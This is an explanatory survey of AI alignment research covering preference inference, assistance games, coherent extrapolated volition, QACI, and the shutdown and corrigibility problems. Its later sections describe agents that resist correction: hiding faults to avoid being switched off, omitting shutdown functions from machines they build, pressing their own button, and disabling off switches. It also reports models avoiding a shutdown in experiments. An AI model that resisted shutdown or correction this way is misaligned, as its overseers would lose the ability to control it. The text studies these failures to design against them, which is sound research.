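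There are always many candidates. Suppose we watch someone operate the diamond press described earlier, which breaks half the time when it runs fast, and see them run it slow every day. Let a slow day be worth 1, a broken press 0, and a fast day some unknown amount *f*. With a discount factor of 0.9, always running slow is worth 10. One fast day followed by slow ones is worth

$$f + 0.9\times 0.5\times 10 = f + 4.5,$$

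so the operator's behavior is optimal whenever *f* is at most 5.5. They may think a fast day is worth five slow ones, or they may hate fast days.

The operator's choice on a different press can narrow the range. If the press breaks only one time in ten when run fast, one fast day followed by slow ones is worth *f* + 8.1. An operator who runs this press fast must therefore value a fast day at 1.9 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that seeing optimal choices under every possible set of dynamics would resolve this kind of ambiguity, except for the scale and zero point of the rewards, which don't affect which behavior is best.

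Observers rarely have that much data, so the algorithms need a way to choose among the candidates. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the data, because it makes all behavior optimal. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

People also make mistakes. A common model assumes that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone for whom tea is worth 1 more than coffee then picks tea about 73% of the time, so an occasional coffee is only weak evidence against a preference for tea. The model works less well when people repeat the same mistake. Someone who means to save but spends everything each payday will look like someone who doesn't want savings.

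### The tea drinker

To learn what a person wants from their faulty behavior, an observer has to know how the person's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the planner. It maps a reward function to a policy and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in every possible situation, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that policy.

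Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

Suppose someone takes tea whenever they have a choice between tea and coffee. Three pairs fit:

| Who the person might be | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Best way to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Bring tea |
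| A perfectly anti-rational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Bring coffee |
| A creature of habit who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks tea regardless of reward | It makes no difference |

All three people take tea every time, so a helper can't tell them apart by offering more drinks. If the helper thinks they are equally likely, the expected reward from bringing tea is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, the same as from bringing coffee.

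The helper can't rely on a cautious strategy either. Suppose each drink's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. A helper who always brings tea will fall 2 short of the best possible reward if tea is worth −1 and coffee 1. Flipping a coin reduces the largest possible shortfall to 1, and no other strategy does better. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, more generally, when the reward function is unknown, no policy can guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible one.

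When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to favor short ones, as Solomonoff's method does. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't work here. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior is a million bits long. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the behavior. The habit pair is close to this minimum because it adds only a few lines to the behavior program. So is the rational pair, whose reward function gives 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else.

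Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so every sensible account of what a person wants has an opposite that is almost as simple and predicts the same behavior.

Applied to a whole life, the rational pair implies that people want everything they do, including accidents such as walking into a lamp post. The problem may be hard to see in the tea example because the tea drinker probably does like tea.

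Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, can change what people will pay for goods. An accurate account would have to quantify this effect for each kind of good. People also disagree about what is irrational, and their judgments can change with the order of the questions. The argument is informal, and program length depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI. But the problem of opposites remains even if the sensible account is as short as any other.

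It would help to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation alone can't justify. For example, we might assume that adults usually pick the drink they prefer when they know both well, which rules out the explanation that someone who chooses tea hates it. Complaints can also be evidence, but only if we assume that people complain when things go badly for them, since a perfectly anti-rational person might complain when pleased. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

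How someone thinks can provide evidence about their goals that their actions don't. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does. These goals are opposites in this hand. An observer could tell from her reasoning which one she has, but would have to know what each part of it refers to, which is again the problem of locating objects in a world model.

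### Assistance games

A robot that correctly infers a person's reward function shouldn't simply adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. They also point out that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might show it where the spare beans are, even when they don't need any.

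Their solution is a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of world states *S*
- a set of actions for each player, *A*ᴴ for the human and *A*ᴿ for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where θ is the true one
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that both players share
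- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, known to both players
- a discount factor γ

Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They both want to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right].$$

The robot has a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, but at first it doesn't know what that reward is. Both do better if the robot learns about the reward and the human teaches it, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include learning or teaching.

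The robot keeps track of θ by updating its belief *b* each time the human acts:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

The last term is a model of how people with each θ behave. Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and assumes that tea-lovers choose tea 90% of the time and coffee-lovers choose it 20% of the time. If the human chooses tea, the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. A robot that assumed people were anti-rational would instead conclude from the same choice that the human probably prefers coffee. The behavior model serves as the planner, which someone still has to supply.

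Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its belief about θ. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The coordinator then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which θ is the hidden part of the state and the human's actions provide evidence about it.

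This is much easier than the general problem of coordinating players with private information, but it is still hard. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules at every step, and this number grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor. But according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over beliefs still takes too much computation to do while the robot is running.

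An example shows why people might teach a robot their preferences instead of just acting on them. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, while making one of each earns only 1. But if the robot takes the choice at face value, it will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9. It will respond to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In general, making one of each is better than making two staples when

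$$1+50 > (2+90)(1-\theta),\quad\text{or}\quad \theta>\tfrac{41}{92}\approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. A robot that expects the human to teach in this way will also interpret the choice correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after demonstrations that simply maximised the human's immediate reward. It learned most when it assumed the human's behavior was somewhat random. It learned nothing when it assumed completely random behavior, and less when it assumed perfect behavior, because too many reward functions then predicted the same path. A program played the human, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach this way.

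The robot's uncertainty can also give it a reason to let people switch it off, as studied in the "off-switch game". But the guarantees depend on Θ, the set of reward functions the robot considers possible. If the true reward function isn't in Θ, the robot can't learn it from any evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when a person makes mistakes, a robot that maximises that person's reward may gain by taking over their decisions. The objective protects the person's right to decide only if the reward function includes it.

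### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Until recently, the assistance games that researchers studied had about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a small version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan for the house. The two share a reward, which rises by 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and falls by 1 for each mistake.

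Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant had to learn to guess the person's plan and act on its guesses at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After much tuning, it built about 7% of the house. The tuned version rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which they warn could give it an incentive to stop the person from building.

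AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of times the person placed or broke a block from 200 to 158.

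The assistant also needed a model of human behavior to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that simply tried to maximise the reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. Models that imitated people predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models, which assume that people are rational, performed worst.

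With the chosen model as the builder, the new assistant reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179, compared with 241 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert.

Sixteen people then each built a house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert. Their average ratings for helpfulness, out of 5, were:

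| Assistant | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a human expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero sometimes built a wall too high, but when the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

The experiment shows that an assistance game with an enormous number of goals can be practical. But it avoids the tea drinker's problem because the researchers gave the participants their plans. The researchers therefore knew both the goal and the behavior, and could learn how people pursue a goal. Nobody can supply the true reward function for a person's life in the same way.

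Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, the usual last stage in training chatbots. They propose training language models in an assistance game where the actions are chat messages. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by deceiving the simulated user and might do better by asking for clarification, but it could still gain by deceiving the judge.

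### Coherent extrapolated volition

A person's choices reflect what they know now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what people would want if they knew more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but box A is empty and the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for box B his "volition", and giving him box A wouldn't help him.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they

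- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is
- thought faster, and so had time to find better plans
- were more the people they wished they were
- had grown up further together, talking and influencing one another

Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a better person with the case of Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred believes he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Fred's volition doesn't include it.

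To carry this out, the AI would have to locate everyone's wishes in models of their minds and simulate how those wishes would change. Yudkowsky describes three ways the result could be unclear. "Spread" means the prediction is uncertain. "Muddle" means the wishes conflict, as when someone will complain whether or not they get a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

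The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than making it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but it isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with it.

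CEV is also meant to correct itself, first by working out what process people would want in its place. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer for help or shut down safely. Yudkowsky changed the proposal within two days of drafting it because the rules for balancing people's wishes might have made the programmers' first version too hard to replace.

The proposal is a description in words, not a formal specification. Yudkowsky calls the step that turns knowledge of a mind into a volition "something complicated". That step has to separate Fred's wishes from his mistakes, so it needs the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary for inferring preferences from behavior. An AI with access to Fred's brain would have more evidence than one that only watched him, but it would still have to interpret that evidence.

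*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* was published later on Arbital, a website that hosted articles about AI alignment. It advises against using CEV for the first advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that has a limited task. Even phrases such as "know more" are hard to define, so an AI using CEV would probably have to learn what people mean by them.

Critics often ask what the AI should do about matters on which people's extrapolated wishes disagree. Arbital answers that it should leave those matters alone. For example, it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes don't even agree on survival, the designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate. But if they keep trying until the result looks right, their own judgment determines much of that result. Arbital also warns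 that they might end up accepting the first version whose flaws they fail to notice.

A rule for resolving disagreements can be dangerous too. In one proposal, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others consider it 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree is then worth

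$$0.99\times 1 + 0.01\times(-100) = -0.01.$$

An empty future is worth 0, so they would do better to give the 1% every resource in return for a promise not to create the hell.

The designers must also decide whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, partly because this is a simple rule that many people might accept. It would leave out other mammals because people might be wrong about these animals' moral importance, and because the animals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible. Arbital concedes that these two reasons also seem to justify including only the people who build the AI. It adds the political reason that animals can't withdraw their support from the project.

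One reader of the article listed several other possible rules, such as giving weight to everyone who has ever lived or to future generations, and argued that none was an obvious point of agreement. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal weights may fail because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Arbital responded by adding sections on whom to include and on what to do if most people turn out to be selfish. In the latter case, the project's contributors could reject the result, and the AI would extrapolate again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This may prevent a disaster, but it also gives the contributors a veto that others lack.

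As of April 2026, LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still explained the idea in Yudkowsky's words from 2004, which nobody has turned into a program.

### A simulated person with time to think

A more precise definition came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by how to find it. The definition has three steps:

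1. Describe a particular person's brain mathematically.
2. Simulate that brain in an imaginary environment with powerful resources and plenty of time to think.
3. Let *U* be whatever utility function the person eventually writes down.

The AI's goal is to maximise *U*, but it never has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can count those primes, but number theory gives a good estimate: about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ is prime. An AI might likewise become confident that the person wouldn't choose a universe of paperclips, long before it could work out the rest of *U*.

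This approach partly avoids the tea drinker's problem. It requires only a prediction of what the person would do in the simulation, so the designer doesn't have to separate the person's planner from their reward function. The person can do that themselves by reflecting on which of their impulses were mistakes. But the designer still assumes that a conclusion reached in this strange setting is the right one to act on.

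The obvious way to locate the person's brain is to look for the shortest program that reproduces recordings of their behavior. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) explains why this might fail. If the laws of physics are simple enough, the shortest program may describe the whole universe without isolating the person. If a far more powerful agent is simulating the person, the program may describe that agent instead, and the agent might then be able to choose the AI's goal.

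Another danger is that the simulated person may think about the AI that will act on their answer. In a discussion of Christiano's LessWrong post *formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader worried that if the person predicts the AI's behavior and responds to the prediction, the AI could choose its behavior so that the person writes down a goal that is easy to maximise. The reader considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The reply was that the AI has no such influence if the simulated process does not take the AI into account. That is a reasonable answer, but this condition may be hard to ensure with a person who has a long time to wonder why they are there. In another thread, *an argument against indirect normativity*, a participant acknowledged a related weakness of the approach, involving threats from a hypothetical AI.

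The AI would also have to rely on approximations, and it is hard to specify which ones are acceptable. It could correctly predict most of the person's reasoning over a long process of reflection and still get their conclusion wrong.

Christiano described this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but never considered it an adequate solution. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* extends the approach to decision theory. A designer who doesn't know what it means to choose well could define choosing well as whatever they would conclude it means after ideal reflection.

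### Asking a different question

In an attempt to avoid describing a brain, the research group Orthogonal proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which has the AI look for two computer files. A person receives one file containing a question, works on it for a fixed time and saves an answer in the other. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different.

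Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, express this in mathematics. In outline, the formula does the following:

1. It considers many possible worlds and looks in each for the question file and the answer file.
2. It separates the question file from the rest of the world and puts a new question in its place.
3. It follows the changed world forward until the person has finished.
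4. It reads the new answer from the place where the old one was.

The person's answer can include notes for a later round, so a series of short sessions could add up to a long period of reflection. The result would determine the AI's utility function. The formula therefore simulates an ordinary person at a desk, along with the world around them.

The main difficulty is finding the files. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, then tries to find the data "in the same way" in other worlds. The function would usually return garbage, but the hope is that the correct way of locating the files works often enough to stand out from the noise.

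Large files make accidental matches less likely. A rule that points to four unrelated bits has a one in 16 chance of matching a four-bit question, but an accidental match with a million random bits is practically impossible. Copies are harder to deal with. If the formula changes a backup of the question and the person reads the original, they will answer the old question. Another agent with access to the file could also plant copies of it. Orthogonal has written separately about this "blob location problem", which *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists as a topic.

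Readers of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* asked how the approach would handle a goal such as making diamond. Orthogonal replied that specifying diamond is harder than aligning an AI, because the definition has to stay valid when the AI's model of physics changes. It said that a file causally connected to a person is easier to specify, and that if that person wanted diamond, QACI would produce a diamond-maker.

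Orthogonal's argument has some merit, because a program can check exactly whether a string of bits matches a file, while no such test exists for diamond in an unfamiliar physics. But the formula must also put a new question into the world so that it reaches the person, and then predict their response, which requires an accurate model of much more than the file. Orthogonal also acknowledges that the approach lets the person in the interval determine the AI's values.

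Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details of the formula. But Orthogonal's plan also needs an AI that takes a mathematical goal as input and pursues it, and nobody has built one that could use this formula. Today's most capable systems learn their goals through training, so giving one the formula to read would not make the formula its goal.

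## Goals that let people correct the agent

None of the methods so far guarantees that an agent will pursue the goal its designers intended, so the designers need to be able to stop it and change its goal. Installing an off switch isn't enough, because an agent that plans ahead will take the switch into account. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that give an agent no reason to interfere with the switch.

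### Why a fixed goal resists correction

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make diamond, and it will make 100 grams this week if nobody stops it. It has a fault, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will notice and switch it off before it makes anything. Hiding the fault would reduce that chance to 10%, but would also reduce the agent's output by 2 grams. Its expected output is 0.5 × 100 = 50 grams if it leaves the fault visible and 0.9 × 98 = 88.2 grams if it hides it. The agent therefore hides the fault, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

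The same reasoning applies to changing the goal, which is why the rock-gathering agent in the grid world avoided the user who would have corrected it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an agent may resist correction even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument considers one goal at a time. An agent might also value people's wishes or welfare, and resisting shutdown could conflict with those. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so anyone who expects agents to resist shutdown even then must assume something about what else they value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that knowing what most possible goals would favour tells us little about how an agent with a particular goal will behave. Both points are fair,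 but a designer who relies on them has to give the agent the right additional goals and weight them heavily enough.

The experimental evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that their next step in a task would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

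### The requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

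They studied a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button, and listed five requirements for its utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

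Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the agent's incentive to deceive people or tamper, rather than penalise these behaviours. They argue that an agent facing a penalty would still gain from deceiving people, so it would search for methods that the definition of "deception" fails to cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

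### Utility indifference

Let *U*ᴺ be the utility function for normal operation and *U*ˢ one that rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses *U*ᴺ if nobody presses the button and *U*ˢ if somebody does. If shutting down scores 1 in the diamond example, the agent will hide its fault. If shutting down scores 200, the agent will try to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the score equal to the value of continuing would work at first, but that value changes with the agent's prospects as it operates.

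Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique from Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the score automatically. If *a* is the agent's action before anyone decides about the button, the combined utility function is

$$U=\begin{cases}U^N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U^S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

with the correction term

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U^N\mid \text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U^S\mid \text{pressed};a].$$

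The first part of *f* compensates the agent for what it would have achieved by continuing. The second cancels what it expects to score for shutting down. In the diamond example, with 1 point for shutting down:

| | Leave the fault visible | Hide the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone presses the button | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *U*ᴺ if nobody does | 100 | 98 |
| *U*ˢ if somebody does | 1 | 1 |
| Correction *f* | 99 | 97 |
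| Expected utility without *f* | 50.5 | 88.3 |
| Expected utility with *f* | 100 | 98 |

The chance that someone will press the button no longer matters to the agent, so it won't give up even a fraction of a gram to change that chance. Once someone has pressed the button, *f* is fixed, and the agent can still gain the point by shutting down.

Soares and colleagues found that this agent fails the requirement about building other agents. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would result in 1 gram less diamond. If the machines are built not to respond, *U*ˢ is −1,000 when someone presses the button. The correction then rises to 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which cancels the penalty and leaves the agent with an expected utility of 100. With responsive machines, its expected utility is 99. The agent therefore leaves out the shutdown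 function, no matter how little diamond this saves or how bad the result is.

The agent also has an incentive to press its own button after bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *U*ᴺ given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same amount after tails, so building the arm raises its expected utility to 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

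Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixed by changing how the agent calculates what would happen if the button weren't pressed. They considered the machinery problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem, but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

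*U*ˢ would still need to be defined even if the two functions could be combined perfectly. If an agent is constructing a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people, while dismantling its work safely could take days.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about the human's utility, whereas the indifferent agent learns nothing from that decision. This is a small assistance game in which the robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

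Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the human, and the human judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, deferring to a perfect judge is worth

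$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This advantage depends on the human's decision being related to *U*. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would give a random mixture of acting and stopping, which can't beat choosing the better of the two.

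Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 10=6-10e,$$

which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring 9.8 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.02. In this example, a robot that favours acting will defer only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain never gains by deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone.

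Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is its slope, which measures how well the human's decision tracks the action's value. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of informed correction, and the second is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

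A robot shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful. In simulations, the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

In this game, the robot learns only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. MIRI makes a related objection, that an AI can be uncertain about the wrong things. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Soares and colleagues gave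 a similar example in 2015. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Wrong priors, unreliable answers and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make such a robot ignore the human's recommendation. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes it value the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, so 5% of all cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases bring at most 2 each, so the human's expected outcome is a loss.

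Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the command. Forcing the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the human's expected utility to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, but the faulty robot still avoided the button if doing so brought even a tiny benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function or other parts of the system are wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, so engineers still have to choose a suitable goal.

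Even a robot without programming errors may have good reason not to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a robot called Rob that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth

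$$0.9(1-e)\times45-0.1e\times5=40.5-41e,$$

so Rob stops asking once *e* is above about 1.2%. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves, so an error rate that high is easy to believe.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, because Alice's answer is more likely to do harm than good. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if Rob's prior is sensible. The off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers can't specify a reward function correctly, and specifying the prior is presumably just as hard.

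Neth also questions whether advanced agents will always value information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can favour avoiding evidence that might mislead. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, which no practical system can guarantee. Neth concludes that assumptions strong enough to prove that a robot will defer may not hold for real systems, and that weaker assumptions prove much less.

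Another assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

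| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

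In this example, bypassing the human is better by the human's own standards. Even when the human is perfectly rational and the robot has exactly the right goal, they can do best if the robot sometimes disables its off switch. But an outside observer would then find it harder to tell that robot from one with the wrong goal.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes acts without asking when the human knows the full number. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again, but Garber and colleagues prove that a more limited message can make it defer less.

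### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. As Thorstad explains one of the theorems, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects after one. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause a press.

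One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this condition, giving the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent could also care about obeying, but the designer would then have to define interference, which brings back the objection to penalties.

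Thornley's own solution gives up completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. The agent has preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time before shutdown. Suppose an agent makes 5 grams of diamond a day for up to two days. There is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off after the first day, and it can use 1 gram to reduce that chance to 10%.

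| | Shut down after one day | Runs for both days | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Interfere | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and interferes. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone.

Being indifferent between the two lengths wouldn't be enough, because indifference, unlike a lack of preference, turns into a preference when either length comes with any small bonus. An eleventh gram for running both days would again give the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown.

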